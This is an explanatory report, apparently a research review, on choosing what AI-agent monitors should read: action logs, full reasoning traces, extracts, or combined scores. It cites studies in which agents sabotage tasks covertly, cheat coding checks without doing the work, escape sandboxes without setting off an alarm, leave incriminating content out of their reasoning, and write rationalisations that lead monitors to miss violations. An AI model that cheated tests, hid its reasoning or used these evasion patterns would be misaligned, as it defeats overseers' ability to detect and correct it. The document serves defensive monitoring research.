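METR's early work, from January 2026, resembles the British test more closely. METR gave each agent a main task and a second task, and told the monitor only about the main one. The six main tasks included looking up election figures and completing a machine-learning exercise. The nine second tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a known security flaw.

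The monitor scored the probability that the agent was working on something other than its main task. METR set the thresholds so that each monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the runs in which that agent did only the main task. It then calculated the catch rate for runs where the agent had completed the second task, averaged over several monitors:

| Agent | Catch rate without reasoning | Catch rate with reasoning | Reasoning the monitor saw |
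|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% | Full trace |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | Summary |

These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026. An earlier version gave GPT-5 catch rates of 30% without reasoning and 88% with it, a gap of 58 points rather than the corrected 28. METR's list of main findings still describes a gain of over 50 points, so the correction is the better source for anyone citing the study.

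Claude's gain may have been smaller because its summaries left out useful evidence. METR also notes that monitors already caught Claude very often without its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because access to the reasoning eliminated 28 of every 48 misses for GPT-5 (58%) but only 6 of every 28 for Claude (21%). Claude's remaining misses may have been harder to catch, though.

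METR warns that the two agents' results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of runs. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI models monitored the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning. The thresholds were also uncertain, because about six of the 120 runs with only the main task determined where a 5% threshold fell. The margins of error for some pairs of agent and monitor spanned about 50 points. Testers would need to give the same monitor full and summarised traces of the same runs to measure how much summarising weakens monitoring.

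The three-way sorting helps explain why GPT-5's reasoning was so useful. An agent could count the odd numbers in a list entirely in its reasoning, leaving only a number in a notes file. METR acknowledges that even a very capable monitor might not recognise the counting from the log. When the second task was a long puzzle or involved running a security tool, the log contained much more evidence, and GPT-5, acting as the monitor, caught nearly every case.

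Some misses fell between these extremes. GPT-4o noticed that an agent had run a tool that looks for security flaws, but decided that this could be part of the agent's main task. The agent's reasoning could have settled the question, because agents often mentioned the second task there. Those mentions probably made the traces unusually informative. An agent that breaks a rule on its own initiative has no second instruction to mention, and may write only why it thinks its action is acceptable.

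### How an overall catch rate can hide a weak group

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how much of a monitor's success depends on reading the agent's reasoning. They used Terminal Wrench, a collection of coding tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Their sample contained 984 honest solutions and 1,095 cases in which an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated by passing a task's automated check without doing the intended work.

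They classed a case as dependent on reasoning if GPT-5.4 nano caught it when given the actions and the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it when given only the actions. This applied to 251 cases, or about 23%. They describe the other 77% as visible in the actions. In one of these, a command wrote the expected answer straight into the output file. In a typical case that depended on reasoning, the agent copied a file with an ordinary command after removing the processing that the task required.

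How often a case depended on reasoning varied widely with the type of cheating. Of 580 cases in which an agent left out some or all of the required work, 34% depended on reasoning. Of 478 cases in which it tampered with something, such as a program or a measurement, 9% did. Tampering usually requires a command that looks wrong, whereas missing work may leave little in the log for a monitor to notice.

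The 23% is specific to these monitors and thresholds. The share ranged from 9.7% to 43.7% when the researchers changed the action-only monitor and the false alarm rate. They had also dropped cases in which a command named the exploit, so the share of all cheating that is visible in the actions would be higher than 77%. But they counted a case as visible in the actions if GPT-5.4 nano missed it even with the reasoning, and such a case may not have been visible to anyone. No monitor read the reasoning alone, so the 23% also combines two of the three groups described above, and some of those cases may have required both the reasoning and the actions.

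A monitor's overall catch rate is the average of its rates on the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

overall rate = share visible × rate on visible cases + share dependent × rate on dependent cases

Suppose a monitor catches 98% of visible violations but only 20% of those that depend on reasoning. With the Terminal Wrench proportions, 1,000 violations would give these results:

| Group | Violations | Caught | Catch rate |
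|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the actions | 770 | 755 | 98% |
| Dependent on reasoning | 230 | 46 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 801 | 80% |

The monitor catches 80% of violations overall, but it misses four in five of those for which a developer would most want it to read the reasoning. The overall rate would also change with the mix of violations. The same monitor would catch 90% if only 9.7% of violations depended on reasoning, and 64% if 43.7% did.

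Shiromani and Richter saw the same effect when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered traces and left the actions unchanged. Its overall catch rate fell from 98% to 73%. The rate fell from 100% to 92% on visible cases, but from 96% to 4% on cases that depended on reasoning. The formula gives 0.77 × 92 + 0.23 × 4, or about 72%, close to the measured 73%. The researchers therefore recommend separately reporting the rate on cases that depend on reasoning.

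The near-total failure came from a controlled alteration, and the researchers did not see it in live agents. In a separate experiment, three live agents were told to cheat and did so 127 times across 27 tasks. The monitor, with thresholds set on each agent's honest work, caught every case, although it caught 13 only narrowly. The main danger of a high overall rate may be that people relying on it would have no warning if traces later became less informative.

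### What could explain the opposite results

On Terminal Wrench, monitoring worked slightly better with the reasoning and actions than with the actions alone, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.92. METR also found that adding the reasoning helped. In the British test, adding it made monitoring worse, although the monitor had the same log in both versions.

| | OpenAI, December 2025 | METR, January 2026 | Shiromani and Richter | Still to establish for the British test |
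|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 24 environments, including health questions and coding | Six main tasks and nine second tasks | Command-line coding | What the agents were doing |
| Violation | Cheating, bias and flattery, plus some harmless behaviour | Work on a task unknown to the monitor | Passing a check without doing the work | The rule, and how clearly the log showed a breach |
| Monitor | Several models with varying time to think | Several models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | Mainly GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model and its instructions |
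| Trace | Reasoning compared with actions and outputs | Full or summarised reasoning added to the log | The agent's written messages at each step, added to the log | How long the full traces were and what they said |
| Threshold | Score combines catches and false alarms | 5% false alarms for each pair of agent and monitor | 5% target, 8.4% in practice for the main monitor | Whether each version had its own |

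The mix of violations can explain why reasoning brought little benefit. The British monitor caught 81% of violations from the log alone, so reading the trace could help it catch at most the remaining 19%. GPT-5's reasoning could help much more in METR's test, because monitors without it missed 48%.

But the mix of violations can't explain the harm. If both versions covered the same violations, then of every 81 that the British monitor caught from the log alone, it missed between 32 and 51 when it also read the trace. Its catch rate on those violations would have fallen from 100% to between 37% and 60%.

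Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost far less on visible cases in the Terminal Wrench experiment, even with altered traces. Those cases were already known to be detectable, because the researchers began with cheating that GPT-5.4 nano had caught. Many also involved commands that were hard to explain away. The British violations may have been less obvious and scored only just above the threshold, so a mildly reassuring trace was enough to push them below it. If so, most of the violations that the monitor missed only when it read the trace would have had low scores from the log alone.

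Shiromani and Richter offer another explanation for findings that a monitor can do better without seeing the model's reasoning. In their account, the reasoning decides only a minority of cases, so it can look like noise in the overall figures. That could explain a small loss, but a fall of 32 points needs a more specific explanation.

The threshold is the simplest thing to check. METR treated GPT-5 with visible reasoning and GPT-5 with hidden reasoning as separate agents, each with its own threshold. If the British test used one threshold for both versions, a general fall in scores could explain some or all of the loss.

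The traces are the next most likely cause. METR's agents often mentioned the task the monitor was looking for, and the agents in Terminal Wrench often revealed that they were taking a shortcut. The British traces might instead have contained justifications that the monitor accepted. They might also have been much longer than the messages in Terminal Wrench, which can differ from a model's full private reasoning.

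Length can also cause misses when a record is too long for the monitor to read. In METR's test, this happened to certain monitors on some records with visible reasoning. It affected 23% of the runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model with a small input limit. METR's main results scored these failures as zero, which made them misses, but METR left them out when it calculated the catch rates for GPT-5 and Claude. If the British testers also counted unreadable records as misses, the trace could have raised the miss rate without misleading the monitor.

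Differences in task and monitor are harder to assess. A weak monitor might handle a short log well and a long trace badly, but METR and OpenAI both averaged over or varied their monitors and still found that reasoning helped. The source of the test records could also matter, as UK AISI found with synthetic ones. None of these studies tested the British monitor on another study's records, or another study's monitor on the British records. Running both combinations would show whether the harm from the trace depends on the monitor or the records.

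## Choosing what to show the monitor

The British test compared two inputs, the log alone and the log with the full trace. A developer can also show the monitor only the trace, shorten the trace before adding it to the log, or score the log and the trace separately and combine the scores.

Arike and colleagues (2026) compared versions of all five in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* They used three settings:

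- **SHADE-Arena**, where agents work as personal assistants in long sessions
- **MLE-Sabotage**, where they do machine-learning engineering
- **BigCodeBench-Sabotage**, where they solve software problems in a single step, which allows large samples

In each setting, the agent either did only its assigned task or also did a harmful second one, and the monitor had to tell these two kinds of run apart. The researchers scored the results with a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false alarm rates.

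In seven of the eight pairs of monitor and setting tested, the best input was a filtered version of the record. In the eighth, SHADE-Arena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor, showing the monitor everything was best. Showing it only the actions was worst in five pairs and best in none.

These results support the British finding that adding a full trace can be a poor choice, but they don't support going back to the action log alone. Actions alone were the worst input in all but three pairs. In those three, some input that included reasoning did worse, so the British ranking isn't a complete surprise. The comparison may also slightly understate how well action-only monitoring works, because Arike and colleagues counted only tool calls as actions and treated everything else the agent wrote as reasoning. An action log normally includes the agent's final report as well.

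### The log alone

An action-only monitor can catch any violation that leaves a recognisable mark in the commands, results or final report. It usually takes the least compute because the record is short. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check, fast enough to run before every action. It caught 38 of 40 violations that a single action revealed, but a smaller share of those that built up over several actions.

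The quality of the log matters a great deal. When that monitor had only partial observations, it caught fewer of the cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 8 in 120, though that rise could be chance. If detection and false alarms both get worse, the developer can't fix the problem by moving the threshold and has to record more of what the agent does.

Action-only results also seem to depend less on what the agent believes about the monitoring. Arike and colleagues told some agents that a monitor would read everything and told others that they could reason in private. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better when the agent thought its reasoning was private, while action-only monitors did about the same in both cases. A developer who tests a reasoning monitor only on agents that think their reasoning is private could therefore overestimate how well it will work in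 ordinary use.

When an action-only monitor misses a violation because the log lacks evidence, its output doesn't reveal the failure. In the earlier example of the agent that ranked a job applicant lower because of her age, the monitor would give the record a low score and explain, correctly, that the log looks normal. To find such failures, testers can look for violations whose scores fall in the middle of the scores for clean records, then give the same logs to a stronger monitor. If it does no better, the logs probably don't contain the evidence.

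### The trace alone

The trace alone is enough to catch violations like the age discrimination. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse with actions alone than with reasoning alone or with all messages. The paper studied two small models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing. On some tasks, adding passes reduced what a monitor could learn from the actions more than it reduced what the monitor could learn from the reasoning.

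A trace-only monitor can't check whether the agent did what it wrote, so it can miss false reports. It could also raise a false alarm when an agent considers a forbidden step and then decides against it in a passage that is easy to misread, because the monitor has no log showing that the step never happened. Many false alarms of this kind would suggest that the monitor needs to see the agent's actions.

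Long traces can also make the evidence harder to find. Arike and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and gave a monitor only the text the model wrote outside its actions. The monitor caught 61.7% of the subtler violations with the mode off and 20.0% with it on, although the records were about ten times shorter with it off. Signs of a violation were easier to pick out of the shorter text, and the monitor also gave unusually low scores to clean records from models without a reasoning mode.

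Reading reasoning can also take a lot of computation. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured how much a reasoning monitor built on Qwen3.8-27B used. Even when the monitor could reuse its processing of earlier text, each check took 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. For agents that run only part of their network for each token, and so do less work per turn, each check took 41 to 64 times as much.

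A single check took 33 seconds on an Nvidia H100 chip. The three agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn, so waiting for the monitor before every action would more than double the running time. Running 24 checks at once reduced the chip time to 3.2 seconds per check. That greatly speeds up reviews of finished sessions, but it doesn't help much when an agent is waiting for permission.

In a test where the researchers pressed agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, letting the reasoning monitor decide whether an action could go ahead cut violations from 45% of runs to 19%. A detector that read the agent's internal numbers cut them to 22% at a tiny fraction of the cost. A reasoning monitor may therefore be worth its price for reviewing a few high-risk actions but too expensive to run on every action.

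### The log and the full trace together

The full record gives the monitor the widest coverage but costs the most to read. With it, the monitor can also catch violations like the false cost report, which it can find only by comparing the trace with the log.

In the typical failure, the monitor gives a record a high score when it sees only the log and a low score when it also sees the trace. Arike and colleagues read some of the records behind their results and found support for the explanation that justifications mislead the monitor. Agents often wrote openly about the second task, and the monitor concluded that the user had asked for it, despite also having the user's full instructions.

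A stronger monitor may cope better with unfiltered records. In every setting, filtering helped GPT-4.1-mini more than it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But developers pay for every record their monitor reads, so many will probably keep using cheaper models. The records in these tests were also short, between 1,000 and 40,000 tokens, and even a strong monitor may have trouble with much longer ones.

### A shortened trace

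A developer can shorten a trace by summarising it or by copying out the passages that matter. Arike and colleagues tested the second approach, which they call extract-and-evaluate. It uses two models, or the same model twice:

1. The extractor reads the whole record, including the reasoning, and considers whether anything in it is suspicious.
2. It copies out the passages that support its suspicion. It does not give a score.
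3. A program sends these passages to the evaluator, with a description of the agent's assigned task.
4. The evaluator, which sees nothing else, scores how suspicious the passages are.

In the billing example, the extractor might copy the new line of code and the sentence "The test only checks invoice 1047, so I can return the expected amount for that invoice." The evaluator would compare these with the task of correcting the leap-year calculation. It wouldn't receive the agent's routine remarks about counting days or its statement that everything had passed. The developer should also give the evaluator the rule against code written only to pass a test, or it would have to infer that such code was forbidden.

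The method worked best in BigCodeBench-Sabotage. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and records from five reasoning models, its catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than that of the best of four other methods: actions alone, reasoning alone, both together, and separate scores combined. For the subtler violations, the gain was 19.9 points.

Replacing only the evaluator with the stronger GPT-4.1 increased the gains to 31.5 and 39 points. This adds little cost because the evaluator reads only the extracts. Suppose a record has 30,000 tokens, the extracts have 1,000, and the stronger model costs five times as much per token. Using the weaker model to read the whole record and the stronger one to read the extracts would cost as much as 35,000 tokens at the weaker model's rate. Using the stronger model to read the whole record would cost as much as 150,000.

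With good enough filtering, longer reasoning became an advantage. Arike and colleagues made four comparisons between reasoning models and their counterparts without reasoning, and in each one the best method for the reasoning model beat the best one for its counterpart. The poor results for monitors that read long traces directly therefore don't mean that the traces lacked evidence.

Extract-and-evaluate did less well in SHADE-Arena. The extractor fairly often classified the second task as harmless, or produced an excuse for it, and left out the most suspicious passages, so the evaluator never received them. Arike and colleagues say they are not yet ready to recommend the method for practical use, which seems right given how much the benefit varied between settings.

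When the method misses a violation, a developer can tell which stage failed by checking the extracts for the incriminating passage. If it is missing, the extractor failed; otherwise the evaluator did. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives a reason to check both stages. The paper organised the monitor's material around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it, which improved results in most settings, but monitors that were better at finding the evidence were sometimes worse at interpreting the agent's decision.

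Filtering can also cause false alarms by removing context. If an agent wrote "I could return the expected amount for that invoice, but the rules forbid it", an extractor that copied only the first half would make an innocent agent look guilty. Copying whole passages or showing the evaluator the action that followed makes this less likely.

### Asking the monitor a better question

A filter may be unnecessary if the developer changes what the monitor has to judge. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user pursued a harmful goal over several messages. In others, a harmful instruction reached the agent through the result of a tool call. With the model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, four of the versions had these AUROCs:

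| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful user | Harmful tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Everything so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Passages picked out by an extractor | The passages | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The monitors in the two middle rows had the same material. On harmful tool results, the one that judged the overall intent did little better than chance, while the one that judged the agent's action was nearly perfect. When the monitor already judged the action, extract-and-evaluate added almost nothing, although it needed two model calls per agent message instead of one.

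The benchmark doesn't settle whether to show the monitor reasoning, because none of these versions removed only the reasoning. Gemma also wrote most of the text in the transcripts, which may make them unusually easy for it to judge. And although the AUROCs are similar, extracts could still help at the 1% false alarm rate that Arike and colleagues used. Still, a developer whose monitor does badly on full records should probably try rewriting its instructions, which takes an afternoon, before building a filter.

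Pramod and colleagues also measured how often the first flag was well-timed, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. They set thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 10%. For harmful users, monitors shown extracts gave a well-timed flag in 50% of cases, and those judging the current action from the full record did so in 43%. For harmful tool results, the figures were 90% and 95%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test records. Choosing them on separate records lowered the timing results for harmful users by about 12 points on average.

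Most of the badly timed flags for harmful users came too early. Someone who reviews finished sessions may not mind this, but a monitor that can stop an agent would interrupt work before the agent had done anything wrong.

### Separate scores for the log and the trace

With separate scoring, one monitor reads the log, another reads the trace, and a program combines their scores. An excuse in the trace can't lower the log's score, because the monitor that reads the log never sees the trace. The monitors can run at the same time, so the developer pays for two checks but waits only for the slower one.

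Arnav and colleagues proposed a version of this in *CoT Red-Handed*, the paper that found misleading rationalisations in traces. Their hybrid monitor took a weighted average of the two scores and did better than monitors that read only the actions or only the reasoning. Extract-and-evaluate beat it and three other methods in BigCodeBench-Sabotage.

Averaging the two scores works well when both the log and the trace contain weak signs of a violation, but badly when only one of them contains strong evidence. If the log scores 90 and the trace scores 5, an equally weighted average is 47.5, which is below a threshold of 50, so the record would not be flagged. The low trace score has then offset the strong evidence in the log, which separate scoring should prevent. Flagging the record when either score is high enough avoids this.

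The scores need a common scale before a program can combine them. Suppose the log monitor gives 1% of clean records a score of 60 or more, while the trace monitor gives 10% of them a score that high. A 60 from the log monitor is then much stronger evidence than a 60 from the trace monitor. The program can replace each score with the share of clean records that that monitor scores at least as high, so that 1% means the same thing from either monitor.

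Separate scoring can miss the false cost report because both monitors could reasonably give it low scores, and no rule for combining those scores can fix this. To catch it, the developer also needs a monitor that sees what both of them see, perhaps with the trace reduced to extracts.

The British figures show how much a developer might gain from keeping two monitors. Here one reads the log and the other reads the log with the full trace. The second catches 32 fewer violations per 100, but that net loss could arise in different ways. Both splits below are invented and fit the published percentages:

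| Per 100 violations | Trace adds no catches | Trace adds some catches |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with the log alone | 81 | 81 |
| Lost when the monitor also reads the trace | 32 | 45 |
| Gained when the monitor also reads the trace | 0 | 13 |
| Caught with the log and trace | 49 | 49 |
| Caught if either monitor's objection is enough | 81 | 94 |
| Caught if both monitors must object | 49 | 36 |

In the first split, the second monitor is a waste of money. In the second split, counting a record as flagged if either monitor flags it cuts the misses from 19 to 6, even though the second monitor alone is far worse than the first.

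False alarms add up too. If two monitors each wrongly flag 2% of 10,000 clean records, together they raise 200 false alarms if they flag the same records and 400 if they never overlap. Comparing the combined system's 94 catches with the log-only monitor's 81 is therefore unfair unless both have the same false alarm rate.

To stay within 200 false alarms, the developer could set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flags no more than 1%. Suppose the log-only monitor then catches 75 violations, down from the 81 it caught when it was allowed all 200 false alarms. Using both monitors is worthwhile if the second adds 11, for a total of 86, but not if it adds none. Testers can also try giving most of the false-alarm allowance to the better monitor.

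Running the second monitor only on records with a middling score from the log would save money, but it would skip violations that leave no sign in the log, where the trace is most useful. A developer could estimate how many such violations there are by sending a random sample of low-scoring records to the second monitor.

### Why the British result is not a reason to discard reasoning

If a developer had to choose between the two British versions, and their false alarm rates were similar, the log alone would be the better choice. But the British miss rates cover only one way of using the reasoning, showing the monitor the full trace along with the log. They don't cover extracts, separate scores or a different question for the monitor.

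The results also don't show that the traces contained no useful evidence. In the invented split with 13 gains, the trace reveals more than two-thirds of the violations that the log-only monitor misses. In each of their eight comparisons, Arike and colleagues found an input that worked better than actions alone, and in OpenAI's comparisons monitors also did better when they read the reasoning. It would be odd to discard the traces because one monitor used them badly.

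Discarding reasoning could also mean not storing it, which would be a bigger loss. Taylor and colleagues define oversight to include both tracking agents while they are in use and understanding incidents after they happen. An investigator may need the reasoning trace even if the monitor that raised the alarm never read it. Traces can contain customers' private data, but a developer can limit who has access to them and how long it keeps them.

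### A procedure for choosing

**1. Developers should test each option on the same records.** They should keep the same monitor model at first, so that any difference in results comes from what the monitor reads. Under every option, the monitor should also see the task and the rules. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. A smaller developer could use the same kinds of material.

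The clean records should include cases in which an agent received or considered a harmful request and refused it. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of such cases with most of the models they tried. A test without refusals would make those monitors look much better than they are.

**2. Inspect the cases where the options disagree.** No thresholds have been set at this stage, so testers can rank the records by score under each option and start with those whose rank changes most. If a violation ranks high when the monitor sees only the log but low when it also sees the trace, they should look for the passage in the trace that lowered its rank. If it ranks high only with the trace, they should check that the monitor's explanation cites real evidence. They should do the same for records labelled clean that rise sharply when the trace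 is added, since the labels may be wrong.

**3. The developer chooses a tolerable false alarm rate.** This depends on how many flags the reviewers can handle and how much harm a wrongly blocked action does. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, when the monitor could block actions, one agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104, and another completed 106 instead of 110. The developer then sets a threshold for each option on separate clean records, treating a combined system as one option with one overall rate.

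**4. The next step is to choose an option, then check the choice on fresh records.** The best option prevents the most harm at that rate. The option that catches the most cases may not be the best if it misses the serious ones. If two options are too close to separate, the cheaper one is the sensible choice.

The fresh records matter because the winner of a comparison tends to look better than it is. If five options with independent errors each had a true catch rate of 80%, and testers tried each on 100 violations, the highest result would average nearly 85%. Testing all five on the same violations makes their errors more alike, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

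A developer may also show different material to two monitors. A check that takes half a minute is hard to run before every command but easy to run overnight. One monitor could therefore approve or block each action using only the log, and a second could read extracts from the full record after the session ends.

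## Repeating the tests when the model changes

A developer's test of what to show its monitor measures how well that choice works for one agent, one monitor and one kind of work. A new version of the agent can make the result out of date even if the monitor stays the same. If the new version writes less about its purpose in its reasoning trace, a monitor that relied on the trace will miss more violations. The false alarm rate can change too, because the developer set the threshold using clean records from the old version. If 1% of those records scored above the threshold but 4% of the new version's clean records do, false alarms rise from 100 to 400 per 10,000 clean sessions.

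The best choice of input can also change. The British monitor did better without the trace, but a new agent's trace might help it if that trace contained fewer excuses or the agent's log contained less information.

OpenAI reported a change of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI said Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. It also described Astra's monitorability as "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths, in a passage quoted in The Stack, a technology news site. A miss rate measured on Sol would therefore probably be too low for Astra. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, which takes significant computation.

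### Two properties that give early warning

Researchers track two properties of the agent that they can measure without collecting any violations.

- **Reasoning without writing** is the ability to solve a problem when the model has to answer at once, with no trace. Researchers express it as the difficulty of the problems the model can solve this way, measured by how long a skilled person would need.
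- **Control over the trace**, which OpenAI calls controllability, is the ability to follow instructions about the trace's content or style.

They are relevant to both reasons for reading traces, necessity and propensity, that Korbak and colleagues gave in July 2025 when they warned that the opportunity to read them was fragile. If a model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, fewer tasks force that reasoning into the trace. If it can control what it writes, its habit of reasoning openly is less dependable.

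Neither property is a miss rate, because models often write out their working even when they don't need to, as Dhoot found, and a model that can leave something out when asked may never do so unprompted.

### What UK AISI forecast in May and found in December

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for UK AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues forecast that oversight would weaken. According to Taylor's (2026) summary, they identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Each was uncertain, but together they made a decline likely unless developers intervened. Current oversight depends on features that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text, and they judged that newer methods were not yet mature enough to compensate.

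The institute's trends report of 2 December 2026, by Taylor and colleagues, followed up the forecast with results from models the institute had tested before release. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published the main figures the next day in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

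*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a different set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a trace is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solves so many of the tasks that they no longer measure its limit well. The post gives UK AISI's figure as 30 minutes rather than 40. Both figures are far above the 7 minutes that the same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass by 2028.

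If mathematics is a fair guide, earlier models would have had to write out their reasoning to commit a violation that takes 20 minutes of planning, but Astra might not have to.

UK AISI also instructed models to leave specified material out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models had explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

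Weaker traces would matter less if monitors could always rely on the action log instead, but the institute found that monitoring actions alone can also become less reliable with newer models. In its test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

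These percentages are shares of all attempts, including failed ones, so they are not miss rates. Some of the rise may come from newer models succeeding more often rather than from the monitor detecting less. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try. Undetected successes made up about 16% of all its runs. Still, a developer that uses an action-only monitor has as much reason to retest it as one that relies on traces.

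Tests also become harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. A model that considers this possibility may not behave differently, but 凤凰网 also reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This fits Arike and colleagues' finding that reasoning monitors did worse when agents believed a monitor would read everything.

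UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### What changed between OpenAI's two studies

Earlier in the year, the evidence on how well models can control their reasoning traces was reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks. Each paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of traces that followed the instruction.

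The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their traces often included remarks about failing to follow the instruction, followed by further failures, so the models had usually interpreted the instruction correctly. Telling them that a monitor would read the trace raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI acknowledged that obeying a harmless instruction about style is an imperfect stand-in for what a misaligned model might do, and called the test an early warning.

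In April, METR (2026) found that a little further training could increase models' control over their reasoning. Fine-tuning models on one set of instructions about their reasoning made them follow the instructions in OpenAI's test an average of 5.9% more often, or 5.0% when METR removed an instruction that appeared in both sets. METR said it was unclear how this would affect agents working over many steps.

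By November, OpenAI had studied both properties and come to a different conclusion.

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties studied | Control over the trace | Control over the trace and reasoning without writing |
| Effect of reinforcement learning | Cut control more than tenfold in one small model | Can increase control |
| Other influences on control | Larger models had more, longer reasoning reduced it | Model-generated training data can increase it |
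| Influences on reasoning without writing | Not part of the study | Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve it |
| Conclusion | Control is unlikely to be a major risk at present | Models will become harder to monitor through their traces |

The two results on reinforcement learning may not conflict. The small model in March trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style earns no reward. Other reinforcement learning may reward following instructions more generally, and a model trained that way could follow them in its trace too. The March result was therefore a poor basis for predicting what further training would do to other models.

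The finding on pretraining may be harder for developers to act on. OpenAI measured pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the actual next token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can later do more without writing out their reasoning. Lower perplexity generally makes a model more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up to make monitoring easier.

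Architecture gives them more of a choice. Press reports described Astra as a looped model, one that reuses its layers before writing, although OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this.

### Training a model to write more informative traces

Developers may also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. Many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought such training could become central to oversight, though they disagreed about whether the benefits would carry over to real use. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that rewards a model for traces that are informative about the output that follows.

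The quantity they try to increase is the mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt. This is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. The training has three steps:

1. The model responds to the same prompt several times, writing a trace and an output each time.
2. A program calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after each of the others.
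3. A trace earns a higher reward the more it raises the probability of its own output above the average.

In symbols, the reward for trace *i* is

reward = [log *p*(output *i* | trace *i*) − log(average of *p*(output *i* | trace *k*) over all the traces)] ÷ length of output *i*

Suppose a model writes four traces about a refund request, and one of them leads to the one-token output "approve". That output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.16. If "approve" had a probability of 0.25 after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the trace would not help predict the output.

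The method caps the reward so that the most informative quarter of traces all earn the same amount, which focuses training on the less informative ones. It also penalises the model if its outputs after a given trace differ too much from the original model's. Without this penalty, training could make traces predict the output in a way that no outside reader would understand.

The reward doesn't need labelled violations or a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. But it trains the trace directly, which OpenAI has committed not to do with its frontier reasoning models. A developer with such a policy would have to decide whether to make an exception for this kind of reward.

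The researchers tried the method on three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor:

| Model | Earlier training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Rewarded shorter traces | Quality of traces, out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewarded passing visible coding tests while evading a monitor | Miss rate for cheating | 98.6% | 62.6% |
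| GPT-OSS-120B, as a customer-support agent | Used invented documents about concealing product defects and about monitoring | Miss rate for false denials | 60.5% | 6.9% |

An AI judge rated how complete and readable the first model's traces were. The score had been 3.79 before the model learned to write shorter traces, so the damage was small. The new training recovered 56% of the loss on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, 42% on the broader MMLU-Pro and 24% on competition mathematics, and kept most of the reduction in length. According to the paper's summary, the method recovers "most or all" of what models lost, which overstates the results on MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics.

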